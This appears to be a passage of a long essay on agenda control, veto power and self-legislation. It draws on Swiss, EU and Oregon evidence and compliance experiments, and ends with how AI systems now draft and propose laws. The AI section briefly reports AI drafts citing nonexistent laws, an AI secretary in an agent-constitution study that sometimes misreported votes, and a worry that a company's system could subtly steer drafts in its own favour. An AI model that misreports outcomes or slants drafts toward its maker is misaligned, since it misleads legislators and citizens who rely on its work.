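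The refusals are rational, because if people who could not judge the proposals always approved them, the proposer would more often choose policies that benefited only itself. Both sides would do better if the policy put to the vote were drawn at random from the eight. Ali and colleagues also find that a broad menu of options can help, but a narrow one can make matters worse. People who cannot evaluate the drafts may therefore veto many good laws and still let some bad ones through.

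### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon was an unusually good place to test the model. Its school districts could raise a certain amount each year without a vote, but that amount depended on what the district had spent in 1916. This fallback budget therefore had little to do with what residents wanted in the 1970s, and in many districts it was too small to keep the schools open. If Romer and Rosenthal were right, a lower fallback should have led to higher spending, whereas it should have made no difference if districts spent what the median voter wanted.

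Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, examined 111 districts that voted on school budgets in 1971. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Districts whose fallback budget, which applied if voters refused the proposal, was just below this level proposed budgets about 14 per cent higher than districts just above it did. The threat of closure was real, since failed votes had closed schools for months in some districts.

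Voters' ignorance seems to have mattered even more. They voted almost as if their schools received no state grants, which raised proposed spending by about 30 per cent. Their ignorance also made the fallback look worse than it was, because the schools would have received part of the grant even after a no vote.

Refusing did not achieve much either. Voters in 42 of the 111 districts rejected the first proposal, but all 42 districts passed a budget within four votes. For the second vote, 16 districts proposed an identical budget, three raised it, and only 10 cut it by more than 2 per cent. Ladha and colleagues found no clear sign that officials learned from a defeat. They suspect that some no voters switched to yes as the schools came closer to closing, and that others who had stayed at home turned out to vote.

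The best evidence comes from Oregon, which from 1987 to 1990 guaranteed each school district at least the previous year's budget in dollars if voters refused a new one. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback budget as a threat. Voters had the same power to refuse as before, but the consequences of refusing were much less severe.

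Some setters exploit their position more than others. In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) found that in Oregon, large districts were the ones that relied on low fallback budgets. In a study of 544 New York districts, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley likewise found that large districts behaved more as though they wanted the biggest possible budget, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. Officials in a small district may want what their neighbours want, which would be close to the case in which the department's favourite is also $50.

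Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025), in *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, studied 7,511 votes on school building bonds in eight states. They estimate that voters preferred more classroom space while districts preferred upgrades such as athletic facilities. In 2000 California lowered the majority required for these bonds from two-thirds to 55 per cent. Biasi and colleagues estimate that pupils' achievement would have grown 19 per cent less if the state had kept the old rule. A higher threshold makes a more reluctant voter decisive, which restrains whoever drafts the proposal but also defeats some proposals that would have done good.

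### Control of the agenda

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that democracy requires the people to control the agenda. In a 1989 passage quoted in *Agenda Democracy* (Carpenter 2023), he says that the people alone should determine "how matters are to be placed on the agenda". This seems to allow citizens to leave proposals to the water department, provided they chose that arrangement and can change it. Dahl's requirement is not met if residents are stuck at $60 because only the department may propose a charge and they cannot change that rule, however freely they vote.

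Carpenter judges an agenda by how closely it matches the people's own and by whether the people can contest or change it. A department that wants $50 could do well by the first standard and fail the second completely. Carpenter accepts that every agenda leaves things out, and that an omission can be democratic if the public would rather deal with other matters.

Carpenter also thinks the agenda includes which problems people regard as public and which solutions they consider possible, as well as the list of final options. In the water example, the department has already decided that the question is how much households should pay. Residents might think the real question is how much water the farms may use, but they couldn't raise it by voting on the monthly charge.

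Citizens who can only refuse laws can still petition and protest, and this sometimes changes the agenda. Carpenter's main example is the campaign against slavery in Britain and the United States, which used petitions to make legislatures take up a question that many people assumed they could not or should not touch. However, the campaign took decades of organising, and it pressed legislators who could themselves put the matter to a vote.

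### Riker's veto on officials

The political scientist William Riker thought voters should expect no more than a veto, meaning a chance to remove officials. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he attacked the idea that voting reveals what the people want. If it does not, he wrote, the people "cannot utter the law that makes them free" (quoted in Ingham 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*).

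His reason was Condorcet's paradox, which the three voters faced with their four packages. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so whichever package the town adopts, a majority would rather have another. The paradox does not arise when the options lie on a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite. Ingham explains that when the options vary in two or more dimensions, there is almost never one that can beat or tie every other. Riker's objection is therefore strongest for complicated laws, where a setter also has the most power.

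The political theorist Gerry Mackie replied that such cycles are rare. Ingham thinks this reply confuses a group that keeps changing its decision with a group whose majority preferences form a circle. Experiments in which groups settle on a decision are evidence only against the first. Ingham argues that the paradox is a bigger problem for Riker's own view. If representatives make the laws, somebody has to explain what it means for them to respond to citizens' wishes, which is hard when every option has a majority against it. This problem does not arise when citizens decide matters directly, because nobody then has to respond to a collective will.

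This is a good reply, and it fits the account of joint authorship, which also does not need a single popular will. But the reply works only if citizens also have some control over the agenda, because the three voters decided everything by majority vote and still ended up with the setter's favourite.

A veto on officials can also give people more control than a veto on laws. If residents elected the head of the water department, a candidate who promised $60 would beat one who promised $80, and would lose to one who promised $50. Romer and Rosenthal point out that the usual argument that the median voter gets their way depends on this kind of competition. But elections are rarely about one charge, and Romer and Rosenthal suspect that most people who stand for a school board want high spending. Even so, citizens who can refuse proposals but cannot replace the proposer have less control than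 Riker would have given them.

### Reasons and changing preferences

Romer and Rosenthal deliberately left out several things, including uncertainty, incomplete turnout and bargaining among voters. They also took voters' preferences as given, which matters more for self-legislation. If the charge residents prefer can change, the department has a strong motive to raise it. The highest charge they will accept is 2*m* − *q*, where *m* is the median voter's preferred charge and *q* is the status quo, so each dollar the department adds to *m* lets it charge two dollars more. With a status quo of $20, raising *m* from $50 to $53 raises the limit from $80 to $86.

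*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) studies a setter who can also decide what information the veto player receives. When the two are likely enough to disagree, the setter does best to reveal only part of the truth, which increases its power over the result. For example, a department might publish its engineers' report on leaking pipes but never commission one on how much water the farms use.

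Discussion can also work in the other direction. Residents might learn from one another that the leaks are minor, or persuade the department that many households cannot afford $80. The department might then want $60 itself. The model leaves this out because it assumes that the setter's preference is fixed and that voters can influence the setter only by threatening to say no. It therefore underestimates people's control wherever officials listen to reasons, as Habermas wanted them to.

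## Evidence from referendums, initiatives and experiments

Romer and Rosenthal's model leaves many questions about real votes open, such as who will make the effort to organise a refusal and whether lawmakers learn from it. Votes in countries whose constitutions clearly separate refusing laws from proposing them give partial answers. Switzerland is the best-known example because its citizens hold both powers under different rules and have used them for well over a century.

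### Blocking and proposing in Switzerland

Since 1874, Swiss citizens have been able to contest the laws their parliament passes, according to Swissinfo. They do this through a veto called the optional referendum. Le News' *Swiss votes initiatives and referenda a guide* (2025) explains that most of these laws take effect automatically, but 50,000 signatures collected within 100 days force a national vote. The threshold was 30,000 signatures until 1977, according to socialreport.ch's *Initiated referenda*. About 5.57 million people could vote in 2023, so fewer than 1 per cent of them can now force a national vote on a law.

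The popular initiative followed in 1891. It requires 100,000 signatures within 18 months (socialreport.ch, *Popular initiatives by parliamentary term*). An initiative can only propose a change to the constitution, and it needs a majority of both the voters and the cantons (the Swiss states) to pass. The Federal Statistical Office (2024) counts the national votes from 1848 to March 2024 as follows.

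| Type of vote | What starts it | Votes held | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory referendum | Mostly, parliament proposes a constitutional change | 242 | 176 proposals accepted (73%) |
| Optional referendum | Citizens challenge a law | 210 | 87 laws rejected (41%) |
| Popular initiative | Citizens propose a constitutional change | 234 | 26 proposals accepted (11%) |

Swiss citizens seem to be much better at stopping laws than at making them, but the two are hard to compare. The 210 optional referendums include only laws that somebody thought worth fighting, and most laws are never challenged. Initiatives must also win most of the cantons, which opponents of an ordinary law need not do. People tend to launch initiatives when parliament does not share their aims, so many of their proposals are, unsurprisingly, unpopular.

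The count also leaves out the effects the two powers have without a vote. According to research McKay cites, the optional referendum gives representatives a reason to anticipate citizens' demands, so that nobody will challenge their bills. An initiative puts a different kind of pressure on parliament, which can respond with its own counter-proposal on the same ballot. The Federal Statistical Office's totals imply that this has happened 16 times. In those cases, even citizens whose initiative failed had made parliament write a proposal on a subject they chose. Nobody can measure these indirect effects exactly, because there is no vote to count when parliament softens a bill in advance.

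Before 1891, the Swiss could block federal laws but could not propose a particular change to the constitution. This was the closest they came to having only a veto, though they also elected the parliament that wrote the laws. Opponents of the governing Radical party, above all Catholic conservatives, used the referendum to defeat a series of its laws. In 1891 the Radicals gave the conservatives their first seat in the federal government. The conservatives' referendum victories had helped win them a share in proposing laws, probably because the Radicals, unlike Geneva's magistrates, needed new laws.

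However, the benefit went to a well-organised party. Someone who dislikes a law but belongs to no party or association will struggle to collect 50,000 signatures in 100 days. Turnout is also low. It averaged 42.5 per cent in the national votes of 2023, so a bare majority against a law would have been about 21 per cent of the electorate, just above the 20 per cent that Massachusetts requires to overturn a town's by-law.

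### One proposer for the European Union

Except in a few cases set out in the treaties, the European Union can adopt legislative acts only when the European Commission, its executive, proposes them (Article 17(2) of the Treaty on European Union). Under the usual procedure, the Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where national ministers sit, must then both agree to the proposal (Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union).

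The Parliament and the Council can both amend a proposal as well as reject it, so the Parliament has much more than a veto. But the Commission keeps some control after making its proposal. If it opposes one of the Parliament's amendments, the Council can accept that amendment only unanimously. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that the Commission may also withdraw a proposal when amendments would defeat its purpose.

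The Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal under Article 225 of the same treaty, by a majority of all its members. The Commission may decline, but must give its reasons. In 2019, shortly before becoming the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen made a political promise to answer such requests with a legislative act, but the treaty did not change. The Parliament's stronger power is to force the whole Commission to resign, which requires a two-thirds majority of the votes cast.

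The European Citizens' Initiative, established by Article 11(4) of the Treaty on European Union, lets a million citizens invite the Commission to propose a law. The rules also require minimum numbers of signatures in at least a quarter of the member states. Most attempts do not reach a million signatures. The process is closer to a petition than to a ballot initiative, because it never leads to a binding vote.

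The first initiative to succeed, Right2Water, asked in 2013 for a law recognising water and sanitation as human rights. The Commission did not promise such a law in its 2014 reply, but in 2018 it proposed new drinking-water rules that included a duty to improve access to water, and these became law in 2020. Another initiative, One of Us, asked the Union to stop funding activities that destroy human embryos. The Commission refused, and in 2019 the Court of Justice confirmed that it had no duty to make a proposal. Right2Water's signatories influenced what the Commission proposed, but they had to wait about four years and could not have forced it to propose anything. Unlike the hundred thousand Swiss citizens who can force a vote, a million Europeans can only require the Commission to answer.

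### Refusing with reasons in Massachusetts

In 1778 the Massachusetts legislature sent the state's towns a draft constitution, which they rejected by a large majority. Many towns sent back objections, including that the draft had no bill of rights. A specially elected convention then wrote a second draft that began with a declaration of rights. The towns had only refused the first draft, but their objections helped shape the second.

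The convention also gave the towns a large say over the second draft. McKay recounts that citizens met in each town and voted on the clauses, each of which needed the approval of two-thirds of the voters. Because the meetings could also consider amendments, towns reported votes on different versions of the same clause, which made it harder to establish what citizens had agreed to. McKay quotes the political theorist Jeffrey Lenowitz's conclusion that it is "impossible to determine" whether every clause got its two-thirds. The convention still declared the constitution ratified in 1780.

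The French revolutionary Jacques Pierre Brissot proposed a way around this in 1791. Local assemblies would suggest amendments to a draft, a convention would revise it, and citizens would then vote yes or no on the final text. France did not follow the plan consistently. In 1793 its local assemblies could discuss a new constitution and propose amendments, but in 1795 they voted on the next one without discussion.

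Napoleon Bonaparte's plebiscites removed the assemblies as well. Voters signed their names in a yes or no column of a register, so anyone who saw the register knew how they had voted. In 1802 they voted on whether Bonaparte, whose term as consul the constitution limited to ten years, should hold the office for life. He had little to lose by asking, because a majority for no would still have left him in power for most of a decade. Anyone who signed the no column therefore risked offending a man who would remain their ruler whatever the result. McKay takes the extremely high approval in many plebiscites as a sign that citizens often had no real chance to say no.

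A yes-or-no vote can be much freer than this. Condorcet thought that once a question had only two answers, citizens no longer needed to debate it in their assemblies, provided they had time to study it and could discuss it privately. A secret ballot would have met the objection about the register, but voters still could not have said that they wanted Bonaparte to serve his ten years and then leave, or that they would accept another five. The towns of Massachusetts could say such things, and the convention had reason to listen because it needed their approval.

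### An experiment on choosing a rule

Freedom is hard to measure, so researchers have instead measured whether people comply with a rule more readily when they have chosen it. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, cite two findings from the field. The economist Pranab Bardhan found that farmers broke irrigation rules less often when they had made the rules themselves, and Bruno Frey found that people evade less tax in Swiss cantons where citizens participate more in politics. Neither finding proves that participation makes people comply. For example, farmers who already trust one another may find it easier both to agree on rules and to keep them.

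Dal Bó and colleagues designed a laboratory experiment to separate these explanations. They divided 276 students at Brown University into groups of four. In each round, a computer paired the members of a group, and each player chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10. Players therefore earned more by defecting, whatever their partner did, and by the tenth round only about 7 per cent of them cooperated.

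The groups then voted on whether to impose a 12-point fine on anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine cuts the lone defector's earnings from 60 to 48, so cooperating, which earns 50, becomes the better reply to a partner who cooperates. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) on average and defecting earns 48*p* + 40(1 − *p*). Even with the fine, players who care only about their own earnings will therefore cooperate only if they believe *p* is above 30/32, or about 94 per cent.

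After the vote, the computer randomly selected whether each group's vote would count. If the vote counted, the majority won, and the computer broke ties. If it did not count, the computer randomly selected whether the group would have the fine. Players learned whether their votes had counted and which rule applied, but not how many people had voted each way. The table shows the share of players who cooperated in the next round in groups that had the fine.

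| Players | The group's vote counted | The computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| All players | 72% | 50% |
| Those who voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Those who voted against it | 41% | 42% |

The 22-point gap across all players is misleading, because groups that vote for a fine contain more people who want one. Supporters made up 76 per cent of the players in groups that chose the fine but only 52 per cent where the computer imposed it, and they cooperated more than opponents in both cases. Dal Bó and colleagues corrected for this by comparing players who had voted the same way, which was possible because everyone had voted, including the people whose votes the computer ignored. The gap was 24 points among supporters and zero among opponents.

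In groups with the mix of voters that chose the fine, choosing it raised cooperation by an estimated 50 points, while imposing it would have raised cooperation by an estimated 36. The 14-point difference is the estimated effect of democratic choice.

Players might have cooperated more only because they learned from the result that others wanted the fine. Dal Bó and colleagues tested this with another 148 students, telling some of those under an imposed fine that at least two people in their group had voted for it. About 63 per cent of supporters who heard this cooperated, compared with 82 per cent of supporters whose votes had counted in the original sessions. On these figures, the information accounts for only about a fifth of the gap.

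The result is harder to use as evidence about self-legislation because some players only believed that their group had chosen the fine. In six of the 18 groups that "chose" it, the vote was a tie and the computer made the decision without the players' knowledge. In these six groups, 52 per cent of choices in the remaining rounds were cooperative, compared with 44 per cent in tied groups on which the computer had openly imposed the fine. So few groups tied that the difference could easily be chance. If the difference is real, though, a government could get people to comply as well as genuine authors do by persuading them that they had chosen a law when they had not.

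The students chose between two rules that the researchers had written. They could not propose others, such as a larger fine or a bonus for cooperating, so they were in roughly the position of citizens who can only ratify laws. The experiment therefore suggests that people may treat a rule differently because they approved it, even if they had no part in writing it. It cannot show whether the students would have complied even better with a rule they had written themselves.

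### Attempts to find the effect again

Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, reanalysed the 2010 data with a method that does not need the votes of people who had a rule imposed on them. The method weights supporters and opponents by their shares of the whole population. The effect of choosing the fine was again positive, at about 13 points.

Dal Bó and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which 216 students at the University of York added up numbers for 20 minutes. Groups of three received either a flat £8 each or 25 pence for each correct answer, and either the group's vote or a computer decided which. Groups that chose payment by results averaged 48 correct answers, and groups that had it imposed averaged 41. But people who voted for this scheme performed better under it. After the researchers corrected for this, the gap shrank to 3.5 answers, which could be chance.

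In the York task, nobody's pay depended on what the others did, whereas in the Brown game cooperating was worthwhile only if one's partner also cooperated. A vote may therefore work mainly by making people more confident in one another. That would be a real benefit, but it differs from the one Rousseau had in mind, which people would gain by obeying their own law even if they already trusted everyone.

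*Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games* (Gallier 2017) used a rule that people could profit from breaking. Members of groups of three each received 20 units and could put any of them into a common fund. Every unit in the fund paid half a unit to each member, so contributors lost half of what they put in while the group as a whole gained. The rule required everyone to contribute all 20 units. A member who contributed nothing saved 10 units, and the fine for contributing less than 20 was only 4.

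People contributed 16.1 units on average in the first round after their group had adopted the rule, and 7.9 after their group had rejected it. Most of this 8.2-unit difference came from the rule itself, which raised contributions by 7.1 units even when the computer imposed it. Gallier attributes about one unit to democratic choice, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

Among people who voted against the rule, contributions varied with how it was adopted, which the overall figure does not show. Those whose group adopted it over their objection contributed 14.7 units. Those who learned that a majority wanted the rule, but that the computer had imposed it, contributed only 2. Gallier concludes that people are more willing to obey a rule they dislike if the majority has really decided on it. However, the figure of 2 comes from just four people, and another 13 opponents, who had the rule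 imposed on them and heard nothing about the vote, contributed 9.8. The pattern also contradicts the Brown experiment, where voting affected supporters in the next round but not opponents.

### Different countries and later generations

In *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?*, Markussen and Tyran (2023) reviewed the experiments on cooperation. They list more than twenty studies in which people cooperated more under democratic choice, eleven with mixed or insignificant results, and a few in which some participants cooperated less. They conclude that democratic choice does not always increase cooperation in such experiments.

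Culture may account for some of the variation. In a Swiss experiment, a mild fine worked much better when participants had voted for it. When Björn Vollan and colleagues repeated the experiment in China, participants cooperated more under an imposed rule than under one they had chosen. Vollan and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that these participants were used to obeying authority. Better compliance with a rule therefore need not be a sign that people are freer under it.

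The effect also seems to depend on group size. Markussen and Tyran report that in one study it was much stronger in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. Voters can infer a good deal about the next person they meet from a vote to punish defectors if only four people voted, but very little if millions did. There is hardly any evidence about large electorates.

Democratic procedures can also help people by changing how their rulers behave. In *A simple twist of fate*, Fatas, Restrepo-Plaza and Banuri (2024) found that citizens in their experiment contributed about as much to a public good with democratic institutions as without them. But the policymakers who distributed the proceeds kept less for themselves when citizens could vote, and citizens ended up better off.

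People often live under laws they had no part in adopting. *Inherited Institutions* studied this in an experiment where a second generation of participants inherited a rule the first had voted on. The first generation cooperated more when it had chosen the rule than when the rule was imposed at random. Participants in the second generation knew how the first had decided, but that vote did not make them more cooperative. If the same is true of real laws, each generation would have to decide on old laws again to get the benefit of having chosen them, which citizens in the veto-only role could not do.

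## What AI now does in law-making

People wrote every proposal in the votes and experiments described so far. AI systems now do some of this work, and their control over a law depends on where in the process people use them. In the town with the falling wells, an AI system could have any of four roles.

- Checking text: the selectmen write a sprinkler ban, and the system finds that one clause covers "wells" and another only "private wells".
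- Drafting on instruction: the selectmen ask for a sprinkler ban with a $50 fine, and the system writes it.
- Proposing unasked: the system monitors the wells and suggests a ban that nobody had requested.
- Enacting subject to human refusal: the system's ban becomes law unless people refuse it, by voting it down or by withholding a ratification vote.

By late 2026, several legislatures routinely used AI for checking and drafting. The United Arab Emirates was building an AI system to propose changes to its laws. No legislature seems to let an AI system enact laws subject only to refusal.

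### From a stolen water meter to the US Congress

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write an ordinance that would stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed it, and it became the first known law written by AI. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders point out in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, on Schneier on Security, that the councillors did not know ChatGPT had written the text when they voted. They doubt that knowing would have changed the result. The only new thing was who had written the ordinance, since the council could still have rejected it like any other.

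Such cases were still rare enough to make news. In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue recalls that in the same year the congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT and called it the first AI-written federal legislation. Three years later, members of Congress treat AI drafting as normal. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), the House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, and staff use about half of them. One office filed an amendment to a defence bill with a summary that still contained the words "Claude responded". House guidance lets AI help write a bill but not finalise it. Nobody the reporters asked knew of anyone punished for breaking the rules, and most staff said they did not know what the rules were.

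Some tools combine checking with drafting. In January 2026 a group of House Republicans published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, prepared with the help of a "Byrd Bot". The Byrd rule limits what the Senate may include in a budget bill that needs only a simple majority. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) explains that the tool searches documents and generates text that complies with the rule. The Republicans chose the policy, and the tool helped them word it to make it harder for opponents to challenge.

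Many drafts go to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, cites figures from March 2026 testimony by the head of the office, Warren Burke. In the two years of the previous Congress, the office prepared 30,494 bills, almost three times as many as members introduced, and 21,484 amendments. It now has 78 lawyers, 58 per cent of whom have served for less than ten years.

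In August 2026 an unnamed person who had advised the office on AI told Politico that its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than writing them from scratch would take. Politico spoke to eight current and former officials for its report, but this claim is one person's judgement, not a measurement. It is plausible because a lawyer who receives a finished text has to work out both what the member wanted and what the text would do.

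TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) quotes an example from Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024. Ballou thinks AI will miss the choice between providing money as a tax credit, deduction, exclusion or grant. Suppose a member wants to give households $1,000 towards a rainwater tank. A credit would cut a household's tax by $1,000. A deduction would cut its taxable income by $1,000, saving $220 for a household taxed at 22 per cent. A grant would also help a household that owes no tax. If the member asks a chatbot only for "a bill to help people buy rainwater tanks", the bill will contain one of these options, and the member may never notice there was a choice.

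TaxProf Blog contrasts this with the methods of Ward Hussey, who drafted many of the country's tax laws after the Second World War. Hussey questioned committee staff about their policy and its alternatives before writing anything. A chatbot that produces a bill in one step skips this conversation. TaxProf Blog suggests that AI might restore some of it if staff used the tools repeatedly to test their ideas. This seems right, since staff could ask a chatbot to list the choices before it drafts.

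### Rules that keep the decision with legislators

The European Parliament has had similar trouble with amendments. *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (Kitson, 2026) reports that staff increasingly find AI-written amendments, some of which refer to laws that do not exist. In one case, an AI tool gave a member incorrect legal advice, and the Parliament's experts needed two days to show that it was wrong.

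In November 2026 Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, accepted that AI can help draft amendments but warned members that it cannot replace their debates. The administration is preparing guidelines that would ask members to be open about using AI, keep confidential documents off public platforms and check everything the tools produce. Staff have had to disclose their AI use since 2024, but members do not have to, and the Parliament may need to change its Rules of Procedure to bind them.

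A constitutional amendment that Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce on 7 December 2026 would go further, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). It would forbid AI from replacing human decision-making in the legislative process and invalidate any law in which this had happened. Despite the headline, it would not ban AI from drafting. The amendment needs two-thirds of both houses and then voter approval, and Krell chose this route partly so that the public would discuss the question.

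Krell did not explain how anyone would prove that AI had replaced a human decision. Suppose two legislators ask a chatbot for a drought bill and receive the same text. One studies it for a week and changes nothing, while the other signs it unread. Only the second has let AI decide, but the two bills are identical, so a court would need evidence of what each legislator did with the text. The amendment also singles out AI, although NPR notes that lobbyists often write bills that legislators adopt with few changes. A legislator who signs a lobbyist's bill unread has given up as much of the decision as one who signs a chatbot's bill unread.

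### A system that suggests laws

Some governments already use AI to look for laws to change. In July 2025 the governor of Virginia told all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies that scans regulations for ways to streamline them. The governor had already set the goal of cutting regulation by a third, and the software suggested where to cut.

In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates' Cabinet approved a plan to leave more of the agenda to AI. Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* describes a database that would combine laws with court judgments and government services, and AI that would track the laws' effects and suggest updates. Officials expected this to speed up legislation by as much as 70 per cent. If that means 70 per cent more drafts in the same time, reviewers would have 17 to read for every 10 they read now.

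In January 2026 the UAE government published a white paper about a "digital twin", a live digital copy of the country's whole body of law. According to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*, the twin's functions include proposing amendments and simulating their effects. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* adds that the system would help draft new laws, within limits set by humans, and measure the results against defined metrics. Whoever defines these metrics will have considerable control over the agenda. If a system counted farms' income from water but not the vegetables people grow for themselves, it might never suggest protecting household wells.

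Much of this is still a plan. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that the government launched an AI adviser to the Cabinet in September 2026. But in November the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the government was working to develop the system for legislation, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports that a new federal decree-law in December required human review of AI-generated decisions and recommendations and forbade AI systems to take over the decision-making powers of government authorities. Humans would therefore keep the power to refuse a draft, but they would be officials, not the citizens who have to obey the law.

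### Drafting for a group of people

Researchers have also tested whether AI can draft for a whole group. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues studied Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political issue, such as immigration or the minimum wage. A language model then wrote several statements that the group might endorse, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose a statement by combining these predicted rankings as if they were votes. The members criticised the statement, and the system used their criticisms to write a new one.

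The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members' views also tended to move closer together. The most successful statements followed the majority's position but included points from those who disagreed. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

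A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, but it shows that a machine can do this work at least as well as the mediators in the study. Unlike citizens in the veto-only role, the participants could change the text by explaining what was wrong with it. However, they gave their reasons to the machine and not to one another, which is odd for a system named after Habermas, whose theory of democracy relies on citizens reasoning together. They were also only stating a shared opinion, and it is much easier to agree that a minimum wage should be "fair" than to agree on an hourly rate that employers must pay.

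### Constitutions debated by AI agents

Two years later, Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had AI agents debate and write a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents, with no human participants. In each session a single language model played every character, including an idealist, a libertarian, an expert on digital rights and a secretary. Half of the sessions added a "Hegemon" meant to oppose the others. The characters made proposals, debated them and voted on each clause. The 40 sessions used six families of models and produced one constitution each, with 627 clauses in total.

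The constitutions shared a core of provisions, including protection against arbitrary termination and a ban on "digital slavery", but otherwise varied with the model. One model family devoted half of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, and another only 12 per cent. A government that picks one model to draft its laws may therefore also be picking the laws' priorities, perhaps without knowing it.

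Many clauses sounded like law but left out details needed to apply them. Of the 86 clauses about ending an agent, only 18 named who could do it, and 27 required something like due process without naming anyone to judge the case. A water rule written this way would promise residents a fair hearing before a fine but provide no court. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that the models recombine familiar legal ideas without working out what a new situation changes. They acknowledge that the debate format may have left little room for such details. The study also tested only six model families, so stronger models might do better.

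The process had faults too. The digital rights expert supplied 36 per cent of the clauses whose source the researchers could trace, against about 15 per cent for most other characters. Ricaud and Galushko think this happened because the expert always spoke first, as its file came first alphabetically. Since the order never varied, the character's expertise might also explain some of the difference. In two model families the Hegemon voted for every clause, and the secretary sometimes misreported the votes.

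Humans chose the subject, the characters and the procedure, and nobody had to obey the result. Only 33 of the 627 clauses mentioned humans. Ricaud and Galushko infer that accountability to people will not appear unless those who write the instructions ask for it. They see the method as a source of material for human legislators, who would have to refine the clauses and decide between them.

The table shows how the work was divided in each case.

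| Case | Who chose the subject | Who wrote the text | Who could refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre ordinance | A councillor | ChatGPT | The city council |
| AI-drafted bills in the US House | Members, their staff or outside groups | Chatbots, with repairs by the office's lawyers | Both houses and the president, whose veto Congress can override |
| AI-drafted amendments in the European Parliament | The Commission chose the law's subject, and members chose what to amend | AI tools, for members who use them | The Parliament and the Council |
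| Krell's amendment | Krell | Krell, as its sponsor | Either house, then the voters |
| The Emirates' planned system | Officials or the system | The system, within limits set by officials | Authorised officials |
| Habermas Machine | The researchers | The system, using participants' opinions and criticisms | Participants, though nothing was binding |
| AI agents' constitutions | The researchers | AI agents | AI agents, by majority vote on each clause |

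### What a perfect drafter would not solve

Better tools could remove many of these problems. A system that never fabricated a law would have saved the European Parliament's experts two days. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, plans a year-long comparison of five AI tools, according to Legis1. The law professor Ryan Calo worries that models trained on existing laws will steer legislators towards what others have already done. This may also be a limit of present models, and legislators can reduce it by asking for something different.

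Other objections would apply even to a drafter that made no mistakes. Someone would still have to choose whether the rainwater bill offers a credit, a deduction or a grant, and perfect wording would not settle which households deserve the money. Calo also fears that legislators who rely on AI will never learn to write laws. A better drafter could worsen this problem, because legislators have less reason to check a tool that is usually right. They might then be unable to judge its drafts when it mattered, like the approvers who could not tell good proposals from bad ones.

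Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer whom McQue interviewed, objects that nobody can hold AI to account because it cannot explain why it chose its words. But even a system that could explain every word would not be accountable unless somebody could replace it or change its instructions, and citizens had some control over that person. Human aides are accountable in this way, since legislators can dismiss an aide who misleads them and voters can dismiss the legislators.

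The companies that build these systems also have a conflict of interest, because they are subject to the laws their products help to write. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who often uses AI, considers it a serious risk that a company could subtly steer drafts in its own favour. A more skilled system would not remove this risk, since it could draft as competently in its owner's interests as in the public's.

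Schneier and Sanders think the risks of AI-written law are not dramatically different from the ones people already live with, since lobbyists also slant the drafts they supply. Their argument is fairly convincing as long as legislators choose the subject and can get a draft from someone else. If one AI system wrote every draft, a legislator who distrusted its version of a drought bill would have no other to compare it with.

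## Whether a human veto over AI lawmakers can count as self-legislation

Citizens in the veto-only role could refuse a draft law, either by withholding a ratification vote or by vetoing it in time. They could not rewrite it, as a legislator who distrusted the only available draft could, nor could they replace the AI systems that wrote all their laws.

The main accounts of self-legislation imply the following verdicts, assuming that the systems draft competently and the votes are fair.

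| Account | Do citizens author the laws under ratification? | Under a blocking veto? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rousseau, if approval is enough (Putterman) | Yes, law by law | No | Only a vote can create a law. Rousseau also wants regular votes on dismissing the government, which the veto-only role lacks |
| Rousseau, if the people must draft (Scott) | No | No | Citizens write nothing |
| Kant's possible-consent test | It does not ask | It does not ask | The test concerns a law's content, so laws made in either way could pass |
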